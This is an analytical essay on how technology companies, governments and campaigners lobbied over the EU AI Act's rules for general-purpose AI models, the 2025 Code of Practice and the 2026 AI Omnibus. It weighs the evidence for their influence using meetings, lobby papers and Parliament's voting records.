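Spending figures are even harder to use, as the dispute over Google's copyright budget showed. If a company pays a trade association, the same money may appear in both budgets. Foreign companies may list a subsidiary's address, so Google's register entry gives its base as Ireland and the Chinese carmaker BYD's gives the Netherlands. Anyone adding up American or Chinese lobbying from the register will therefore miss some of the largest firms.

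### Why meetings don't prove influence

Officials often meet people they already agree with, or people whose objections they want to understand before overruling them. A company that expects a law to hurt it has good reason to ask for meetings, so having many of them can be a sign that it is losing. In 2004 business held about 72% of the places on the Commission's consultative committees, according to research cited by Farrand. Yet a few years later, the Commission's typical position was closer to that of citizen groups than to that of business.

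Totals for "business" also group together interests that opposed each other. On copyright, the corporate interests that dominated the Commission's recorded encounters included both IFPI and Google, so no one could have predicted what the proposal would say from their combined share alone.

A meeting to discuss a draft amendment counts the same as a courtesy visit, and the register doesn't record what anyone asked for. Suresh and colleagues found it hard to tell from the register even which MEPs or laws a lobby was targeting.

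Bouwen distinguishes access from influence but calls access a necessary condition for it. Calling it necessary may be too strong. In capitalist economies, companies make most of the big investment decisions, so governments have reason to avoid alarming them even if no company asks for a meeting. Citizens can also change a decision without access to officials. Poland's government gave up on ACTA after street protests by people who had mostly never met a minister.

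## Did the pattern hold when the AI Act's model rules were negotiated?

The EU negotiated the AI Act through the same procedure as the GDPR and the copyright directive. Those earlier cases suggest that companies would do best while few people were watching, and would lose ground once ChatGPT made AI a public subject in late 2022. Parliament would want stricter rules than the governments, which would remove some of Parliament's in the closed talks. American companies would need European partners to be persuasive. Campaigners could improve the text if they had allies among MEPs, but would struggle to win much without public pressure.

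Such expectations are easier to get right in hindsight. Before the outcome was known, Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, thought it "highly unlikely" that the negotiations would produce strict duties for general-purpose AI.

### A category the proposal left out

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, education and policing. A general-purpose AI model, which can draft a poem or sort job applications, didn't fit this scheme. According to Council minutes that Schyns obtained, the Commission saw no need to define such systems "as only high-risk use is regulated".

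Governments were the first to raise general-purpose AI, in a Council draft of November 2021. In 2022 France, which then held the Council presidency, proposed that the makers of general-purpose AI assess their own systems under lighter rules than those for high-risk AI. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others thought the Act shouldn't cover such systems at all.

American companies objected, mostly in private. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that some of the Act's requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no section on general-purpose systems. Both companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. In September the US government sent the Czechs an unofficial paper with much the same argument.

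Smaller European companies had reason to disagree, because the duties would fall on them if they did not fall on model makers. The European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign BSA's letter against the rules. Microsoft had created BSA, a software trade association. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors included Google, Microsoft and Meta, signed the letter.

In December 2022, EU governments agreed that some of the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide which ones at least a year and a half later. This suited the companies, and few people outside Brussels were following the subject at the time. Schyns attributes the outcome to lobbying but concedes that the Council's secrecy makes this hard to establish. Some governments had also opposed the rules from the start.

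### What ChatGPT changed in Parliament

OpenAI released ChatGPT a few days before the governments settled their position. MEPs were still divided over amendments they had tabled that June. The Greens and the Left wanted to count any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses as high-risk. The Liberals wanted to require only accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity from model makers, the EPP wanted to require somewhat more, and the right-wing ECR wanted no requirements. In early 2023, a note on Parliament's draft still said MEPs would treat general-purpose AI separately.

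In March 2023 the two rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian Liberal Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying as high-risk AI that writes complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, who had steered the copyright directive through Parliament and was now working on the AI Act for the EPP, said this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings between MEPs and lobbyists on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year (*Byte by byte*, 2023).

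Parliament settled on a compromise in June. Its Article 28b created a separate category for "foundation models" but did not automatically treat them as high-risk. These models are trained on broad data, and other companies can adapt them to many tasks. Their makers would have to show they had identified foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of their copyrighted training material.

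*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a paper that OpenAI had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. In it, OpenAI said that its earlier model GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", and recommended scrapping an amendment that might have put its products in that class. The amendment did not survive, and Sarah Chander of EDRi said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for."

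That is good evidence that OpenAI got what it wanted, but weaker evidence that its lobbying was the reason. Google and Microsoft had been making the same argument, and the EPP and the Liberals had proposed their lighter rules three months before OpenAI sent its paper.

ChatGPT seems to have affected Parliament much as the Snowden leaks did during the GDPR negotiations. MEPs had already proposed regulating general-purpose AI in their amendments, and public attention helped the idea win a majority. But Parliament did not adopt the strictest version, and Chander complained that its text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent".

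### Rewriting the text behind closed doors

Once Parliament had its position, lobbyists turned to the Commission and the governments. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, up to the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

The companies proposed ready-made wording for the rules. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own table, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the compromise. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary. The US government also sent suggested edits, including one that would have let companies use experts who were only "sufficiently" independent.

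By October the negotiators were considering tiered rules. Some requirements would apply to all foundation models, and the most capable would also need regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft evidently learned about the talks before the public did. The press reported the plan on 17 October, but Microsoft had sent governments an "updated position" dated 13 October that asked them to regulate only the most capable models.

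Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier, so the two companies wanted opposite things on the main design question. They agreed on copyright and on avoiding the high-risk class, but it is misleading to speak of a single "Big Tech" position.

### Three governments change course

On 10 November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules on foundation models to be withdrawn, and Parliament's team walked out of a technical meeting. The Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate to negotiate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Voss's adviser Kai Zenner told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the Act a "0% or 10% chance".

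A joint paper from France, Germany and Italy followed on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments wanted a code of conduct instead of legal duties. Companies would publish data sheets about their models and could face penalties only after repeated breaches of the code. A parliamentary official told Euractiv (2023) that this was "a declaration of war". The three countries needed only one more government to block the Act, and Table.Media saw no majority in the Council for binding rules on foundation models.

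France had proposed rules for general-purpose AI only the year before. In between, former Google and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris, and the company raised €105 million within weeks. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022, who had said in office that "we need more regulation". In 2023 he wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models, and he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies opposing the rules.

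Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives further evidence of the start-ups' access. Macron hosted Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, for dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and Macron had based an announcement on it the next. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its lobby papers said that the EU should regulate uses of AI, not the models, and the German government took up this argument.

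This is better evidence of influence than a list of meetings, because a government changed its position after hearing from a company that didn't exist when the government first took a position. But it isn't conclusive, because Microsoft and Google made the argument about regulating uses before Aleph Alpha did, and the ministers may have wanted a national AI industry anyway. Much of the evidence comes from campaigners who oppose corporate lobbying. In his master's thesis, *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, Padeiro (2024) noted that academic research on the subject was limited, and he assumed that the lobbying had influence instead of testing whether it did.

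Not all European businesses sided with the start-ups. Meyer (2023) reported in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the creative industries supported regulation because they wanted to know which works the models had been trained on. Voss, an ally of publishers in the copyright fight, said MEPs could not accept the three governments' proposal.

### How the deadlock ended

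The Commission offered a compromise in late November. It kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), and replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". Technology trade associations still criticised the proposed rules as unclear in scope in a joint statement of 27 November, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023).

Advocates of stricter rules relied on experts rather than mass campaigns. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, had urged legislators since 2021 to cover general-purpose AI. In March 2023 it published a widely signed open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued publicly with O that November about whether former ministers should lobby on their old subjects. On 28 November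 a group of AI experts warned the German government that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure". The Commission's compromise predated their letter, but the letter may have made Berlin readier to accept it.

Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved it in March 2024. Foundation models and police use of AI were both obstacles, and IAPP reported strong disagreement over the latter even as the final session neared its end. This probably made a deal on models easier, because each side had something else to bargain with.

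### What the Act asks of model makers

The rules have two tiers. Every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market has four duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out:

- Keep technical documentation about the model, including how it was trained and tested, and give it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
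- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting copyright holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Companies that release a model openly, so that anyone can download and modify it, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the upper tier.

The upper tier covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning those capable or widely used enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Such training costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, for example because they have many users, and can change the threshold.

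The makers of these models have further duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, as reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

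The threshold is easy to check but might miss some dangerous models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that developers can now make models more capable without scaling up the initial training run, for instance by letting them "reason" for longer before answering. The Commission can add models itself, which reduces this problem if its officials know which ones to look at.

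### Requests and results

| Who asked | What they wanted | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | General-purpose AI not automatically high-risk | Yes |
| Microsoft | No section on general-purpose AI (2022); duties only for the most capable models (2023) | No section: refused. Strict duties only for the most capable, lighter ones for the rest |
| Google | No top tier | Refused |
| Microsoft | No mandatory independent experts | Yes: companies may do their own evaluations |
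| Google, Microsoft, Meta | No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Refused: a public summary, though not a list of works |
| Aleph Alpha | Rules for uses of AI, not for models | Refused |
| France, Germany, Italy | A code of conduct with no penalties at first | Mostly refused: legal duties and fines, but companies can use a code to show compliance |
| French government | Lighter treatment for open models | Mostly yes, below the top tier |
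| Future of Life Institute | Rules for general-purpose AI; a pause in training | Rules, but no pause |
| Digital-rights groups | Broader duties and checks on fundamental rights | Mostly refused |
| Creative industries | To know what the models were trained on | Partly |

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as openly lobbying for exemptions for open-source companies such as Mistral. LAION, a German nonprofit that supports open-source AI, also lobbied on the Act, so the exemption for open models had support outside industry.

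Safety advocates did better than digital-rights groups, even though both wanted stricter rules. Requirements to test models and report incidents survived the negotiations. Most of the fundamental-rights checks did not, although the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions such rights. In 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk had helped companies by giving them access to politicians and drawing attention away from harms AI was already causing. The Act's top tier of model rules suggests that the same talk also led to obligations the companies had not wanted. More than a hundred civil society groups opposed a rule letting companies judge for themselves whether a system in a high-risk field was actually risky. Parliament's legal service also criticised the rule, but negotiators kept a version of it.

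The final rules were worse for the technology companies than having no Act or adopting the Commission's proposal, neither of which would have imposed AI-specific duties on their models. But the rules were considerably better for them than Parliament's text of June 2023 or the October plan for outside auditors, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory could call the deal a major victory for the companies.

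Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, praised "significant improvements on the finish line". They had lost the argument that the EU should not regulate models. But according to the Observatory, GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in March 2024, so no European company yet faced the strictest duties.

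### Which expectations held

In 2023 Parliament again wanted stricter rules than the governments did, and the governments removed some of them. But the Council had been the first to add general-purpose AI to the text, and France, which had proposed duties for makers of such AI in 2022, tried to keep those duties out a year later. Governments had mostly defended old national rules in the GDPR negotiations, but they had no such rules for AI, so a new company could change a government's position within months.

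Schyns was wrong to expect no strict duties, if a duty to evaluate and reduce systemic risks counts as strict. She wrote two months after ChatGPT's release, before its effect on Parliament was clear.

Public attention helped both sides, which the earlier cases gave no reason to expect. It led MEPs to regulate models, but it also made AI companies attractive to politicians. In April 2023, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because of the media coverage. People were both excited and worried about AI, whereas few were excited about companies collecting more personal data.

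The expectation about American companies held up well. In the GDPR and copyright fights, they had lost legitimacy because they were foreign. This time European start-ups argued against regulating models, each to its own government, where national companies tend to have the best access. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the Act had noticed American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

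In February 2024, Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. Nobody has shown that it was, and Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules. Opponents of the copyright directive had faced a similar accusation before the decisive votes, and it hurt them. The accusation against Mistral came two months after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, too late to change the text.

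The argument for protecting European champions has also weakened. Fortune (2025) reported that well-funded start-ups in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models, leaving Mistral with fewer European peers. The Act's duties for models had not yet taken effect, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for these setbacks.

The expectation that campaigners would win little without mass protest was wrong, at least for the top tier. There were no large marches about foundation models, yet three of the largest governments failed to keep binding rules out of the Act. One reason is that MEPs were already committed and refused to back down, and another is that companies had called for regulation themselves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that the government should license the most powerful models. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group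 Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI asked politicians for rules, then refused proposals to turn its own safety practices into a legal minimum. Neither Google nor the record companies had ever warned that their own products could be catastrophic, so copyright campaigners had no such warnings to quote.

The European election due in June 2024 also favoured a deal, because a new Parliament might have wanted something different if the talks had dragged on. France, Germany and Italy could probably have blocked the Act, but they would have lost its other provisions along with the model rules. They settled for legal duties a few lines long, with the details of how to meet them left to a code of practice still to be written.

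## What happened to the frontier rules after the AI Act was adopted?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't say which risks they have to look for, who should run the tests or how soon they must report an accident. Independent experts settled these details in the Code of Practice, which they drafted for the Commission between September 2024 and July 2025, and Parliament had no vote on it.

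In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would amend the Act itself. Parliament voted on the proposal, but the June 2024 election had changed its membership and strengthened the right. This time companies wanted a new law, while campaigners defended the existing one.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

A company may ignore the Code, but it must then find another way to show the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises the model rules, that it meets the Act's duties.

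The Commission appointed 13 experts to write the text. Euronews (2025) reports that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The chairs included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch Liberal MEP. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways to reduce it, and how companies should manage it internally.

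The chairs published a draft, collected comments, held meetings and then rewrote the text. The first draft came out in mid-November 2024, with comments due by 28 November. The second came out on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January. The third was due in mid-February but came out on 11 March. The Act's deadline for the finished Code was 2 May 2025, and the experts missed it by more than two months.

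In its calendar for the second round, the European Commission scheduled the working groups for the week of 13 January, workshops for model providers a week later, and workshops for national governments a week after that. The companies that the Code would regulate therefore met the chairs separately, after the other participants had spoken.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to approve the result. Campaigners could not rely on Parliament to restore what they had lost, as they had done with the GDPR, or to reject the text, as it had rejected ACTA.

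### What changed between the drafts

The second draft divided risks into two groups. Companies would have to test for and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear risks or a loss of human oversight, but could choose whether to examine "additional risks for consideration". The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory list to the optional one. Companies would then have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

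CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique from a digital-rights organisation, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the Act, under which a risk is systemic only if advanced capabilities cause it. Discrimination doesn't fit that definition well, because even a crude hiring tool can discriminate. But one of the Act's recitals names harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, so the drafters could have kept discrimination on the list.

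The final Code names four risks that companies must always assess: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but decide for themselves which of these are systemic.

The drafters of the Code resisted industry on outside testing. The Act lets companies evaluate their own models, as Microsoft had wanted in 2023. But the third draft of the Code called for independent external experts to evaluate models with systemic risk, according to techUK (2025), a British technology trade association. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that industry bodies objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments. The final Code kept the requirement, with exceptions for a model that is as safe as one already assessed and for a company that searched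 early but found no qualified evaluator. The first exception could excuse many updates to existing models.

The third draft also called for channels for incident reporting and whistleblowing. Industry lobbyists asked the drafters to remove reporting on "near-misses", accidents that almost happened. Under the final Code, a company must send its first report to the AI Office within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death, and fifteen days of other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health. The Code mentions near-misses only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident.

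Other changes made it harder for outsiders to check companies' work. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, complained in its *EU AI Act* that the second draft had encouraged larger companies to share their evaluations, while the third discouraged it.

The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final Code. This drop is a poor measure of how much companies won, because the drafters also merged commitments.

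### Who had the drafters' ear?

In April 2025, before the Code was finished, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl accused technology companies of weakening it. *Coded for Privileged Access*, their joint investigation, drew on interviews with insiders and leaked lobby papers. It found that nearly 400 organisations were taking part, but that the AI Office invited only model providers to the separate workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the invited companies were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI.

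The roughly 350 other organisations attended large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or type comments. Sources told the investigators that the AI Office never circulated the minutes of the provider workshops, although it had promised to. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

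Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Both complaints could be accurate, because Google was counting organisations while the campaigners were looking at who had direct access to the drafters.

Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society at all. The chairs needed to know how companies test their models, and the companies had most of that information. Bouwen's theory of access would predict this arrangement, because a body drafting technical rules mainly wants expertise.

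The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. In public it stressed that independent experts had written the Code, which was true but did not address the complaint about whom those experts had heard from.

The groups also raised concerns about the consultants who helped the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model makers, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments, so they could have affected which arguments reached the chairs, but nobody has shown that they slanted this work. Christoph Demmke, a public management professor consulted by the investigators, said such ties "may be problematic" politically but are not automatically a conflict of interest. Kroet (2025) reported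 in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June.

The best evidence of influence concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for discrimination to become an optional risk, and the next draft made it one. The shared wording shows that the companies coordinated or used a common source, but the chairs could still have adopted the narrower reading of the Act independently.

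Companies also got much of what they wanted on copyright. The second draft would have made them carry out copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others. In the third, they only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model became a promise to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk. A representative of an AI governance nonprofit said that industry's resistance to external evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The safety rules may have held up better partly because companies cared more about the data their models depend on than about tests that several of them already ran.

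Members of Parliament could do little except complain. In March 2025 a group that included Brando Benifei, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, wrote to the commissioner in charge, Henna Virkkunen, to express "grave concern" that the drafts of the Code were weakening the Act (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)). The US government thought the Code was too strict, and in April its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the text.

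The argument about access continued to the end. In late June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access to the latest version. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process, while other campaigners stayed because they feared the text would become even weaker without them.

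### Who signed?

Model makers could refuse to sign the Code, a form of leverage that companies lacked over the GDPR or the copyright directive. Google cast doubt on its participation, and Meta's chief lobbyist said that it would not sign without significant changes. A voluntary code that the largest developers ignored would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources", and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get the companies to sign.

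Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. So did OpenAI, Anthropic and the French start-up Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. It had made a similar criticism in early 2025, when it called the second draft "regulatory overreach".

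Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the companies won only part of what they wanted, and so does the decision by firms that had complained for months to sign anyway. Those firms had reason to sign, because the Act's duties would apply with or without a Code, and the Commission could have written binding common rules if the drafting had failed. They probably preferred a text they had helped to shape.

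The final Code was weaker than the second draft on discrimination and copyright, but stricter than the Act itself on outside testing, so whether it was a win for industry depends on which of the two it is compared with. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that companies had secured a much weaker Code, but they did so more than two months before the final version.

Signing also brought further access. In January 2026 the signatories met for the first time as a taskforce to support the Code's implementation, according to AIG (2026), a newsletter on EU policy.

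### What the AI Omnibus changed

The Commission published the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, alongside the proposed GDPR changes, as part of a drive to simplify EU law. National leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" a year earlier. Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Omnibus took just over seven months from proposal to adoption, compared with more than four years for the GDPR.

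The negotiators were in a hurry because the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the final vote, lists the main changes:

- The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.
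- Machinery no longer falls directly under the Act. The Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery instead.
- National authorities have until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under supervision.
- AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, will be illegal from December 2026.

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also softens a duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure employees understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. The text also lets more companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias.

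The duties on frontier models seem not to have changed. None of the changes that the Council lists alters what model makers must do under Articles 53 and 55. Fergurson and Sochacka (2026), in *Plenary round-up*, a summary from Parliament's research service, likewise say that the law postpones parts of the Act but leaves its core provisions unchanged. The AI Office gained some power over the companies that make these models. It now has sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both the system and the model, with exceptions for areas such as policing and finance.

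Several things may have protected the model rules. They had applied since August 2025, so it was too late to postpone them. Most of the large developers had signed the Code and started to organise their work around it. Many of the businesses asking for relief were manufacturers, banks and employers that use AI, and the high-risk rules mattered more to them. The public record doesn't show which of these factors counted most.

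The Commission's proposal did not include a ban on sexual deepfakes. Parliament pushed for one after a scandal in early 2026 over sexualised images of real people produced by Grok, xAI's chatbot. Anyone opposing the ban would have had to defend such images in public. The ban also gave the Commission something popular to announce. Its press release, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), put the ban in the headline, while Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported critics' view that Europe was giving in to the big technology companies.

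### Comparing the package with lobby papers

In January 2026 the two campaign groups that had investigated the Code set the Commission's proposals for the AI Act and the GDPR next to companies' lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) quotes the proposed change to each provision and then what companies and their associations had asked for. For the AI Act, the matches concern the delay, the registration of AI systems and the use of sensitive data. The final law allows a further comparison, which the groups could not make at the time:

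| Request | Who made it | Commission, November 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules until at least 12 months after technical standards are ready | DIGITALEUROPE; CCIA asked for something similar | A delay of almost a year and a half | Fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| No registration for systems that a company judges not to be high-risk | DOT Europe; DIGITALEUROPE wanted to abolish registration altogether | Agreed | Refused, but companies have to register less information |
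| Use of sensitive data to correct bias in all AI systems and models | Google and the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association | Largely agreed | Agreed, where strictly necessary |
| Pause the whole Act | Meta | Refused | Refused |

The registration rule was a safeguard because the public register lets others see when a company has judged its own system not to be high-risk. The Commission proposed removing the register entry, but legislators restored it. Trade associations therefore clearly succeeded with the Commission, but that success did not last through the negotiations between Parliament and the Council.

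The comparison is good evidence that companies asked for what the Commission proposed, but much weaker evidence that the Commission proposed it because they asked. The Commission had an obvious reason of its own for the delay, since the standards that tell companies how to comply were late and many countries had not yet set up their authorities. Companies had complained about these problems, which were real.

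The method also favours matches. The groups started from the provisions that the Commission wanted to change and looked for lobbyists who had asked for something similar. So many associations submitted papers that the groups were likely to find a match in most cases. Starting from the companies' requests would have turned up more failures, such as Meta's request for a pause. The groups do acknowledge where another industry seems to have mattered more, as insurers did on automated decisions under the GDPR.

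Calls for relief also came from outside the technology industry. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. As in 2023, the argument sounded better coming from European firms than it would have from American ones alone. The Trump administration also supported a delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the digital industry's annual lobbying budget at €151 million, up from €113 million in 2023. These figures show how much the industry cared, but not which provisions the money affected.

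### Was the Omnibus a change of direction?

Many campaigners described the package as a betrayal of the EU's earlier defence of digital rights. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (*Internet Policy Review*, August 2026), Oleart and Flores Moleón disagree. They argue that the EU was already on this path and the Omnibus only moved it along faster. "Technosolutionism" is the habit of treating social problems as technical ones that better technology can fix. Their article is about "sociotechnical imaginaries", the shared visions of the future that a society hopes to reach through technology.

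The study is a close reading of the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group published in 2019, the AI Act and the Code of Practice. It codes passages under eight headings, including the future each text describes, the risks it names and who is responsible for dealing with them. The 2019 guidelines treat ethics as a continuing debate that should involve citizens, and they include environmental and social effects. The Act presents AI as beneficial in almost every field as long as someone manages the risks. In the Code, trust depends mainly on documents. Companies write their own safety frameworks, define what level of risk is acceptable and report to the AI Office. The environment and the workers who label training data are missing from the Code.

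If everyone involved treats AI safety as a matter of tests and reports, companies have an advantage before they ask for anything, because they know most about them. A comparison of lobby papers can miss this advantage. It resembles the record industry's success in getting the Commission to think about a "value gap".

But the study can't show that companies caused this, because it doesn't compare drafts, lobby papers or votes. The texts also had different purposes, and a manual for complying with a law is likely to be more technical than a set of ethical principles, whoever writes it. The companies' strong resistance also casts some doubt on the claim of continuity. Meta probably wouldn't have refused to sign a text that simply reproduced its own views, though a company can accept a general approach and still resist the parts that cost it money.

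The article came out after the Omnibus took effect but still describes it as a proposal, so its judgement doesn't account for the restored register or the ban on sexual deepfakes.

### How the new Parliament voted

Parliament approved the final deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a record compiled from Parliament's roll calls, gives the result by group:

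| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP, conservative) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Social Democrats | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Liberals (Renew) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
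| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Support in Parliament fell by 146 votes between March, when 569 MEPs backed its negotiating position, and the June vote. iubenda, a compliance company, concluded from the drop in its summary, *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, that simplification was more divisive than it looked. The three groups furthest to the right accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions in June, so they probably supplied most of the lost votes, although the totals can't prove it.

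The national split was also unusual, with only seven French MEPs voting in favour and 57 abstaining. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that much of the French Liberal and Socialist delegations withheld support, as did the French members of the Patriots.

According to the January comparison, Meta had 38 meetings with MEPs from the ECR and the two far-right groups after the 2024 election, against one in the whole previous term. Part of that increase must come from Parliament's stricter disclosure rules. Only 33 members of those groups supported the law in the final vote. Meta may have wanted larger cuts than the deal contained, so the abstentions in those groups don't show that its meetings failed.

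The new Parliament was more willing than the old one to loosen the AI Act. In 2023 a Social Democrat and a Liberal led the work on the Act and pressed for stricter rules than the governments wanted. In 2026 the lead MEPs came from the EPP and the Liberals, and Parliament accepted delays of a year or more. But it also insisted on fixed dates, so that late standards would not give companies more time, and it added a new ban.

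The deadline probably helped the MEPs who wanted safeguards. If the talks had failed, the high-risk rules would have applied in August, which the companies badly wanted to avoid. The Social Democrats and Greens could therefore ask for concessions in return for their votes.

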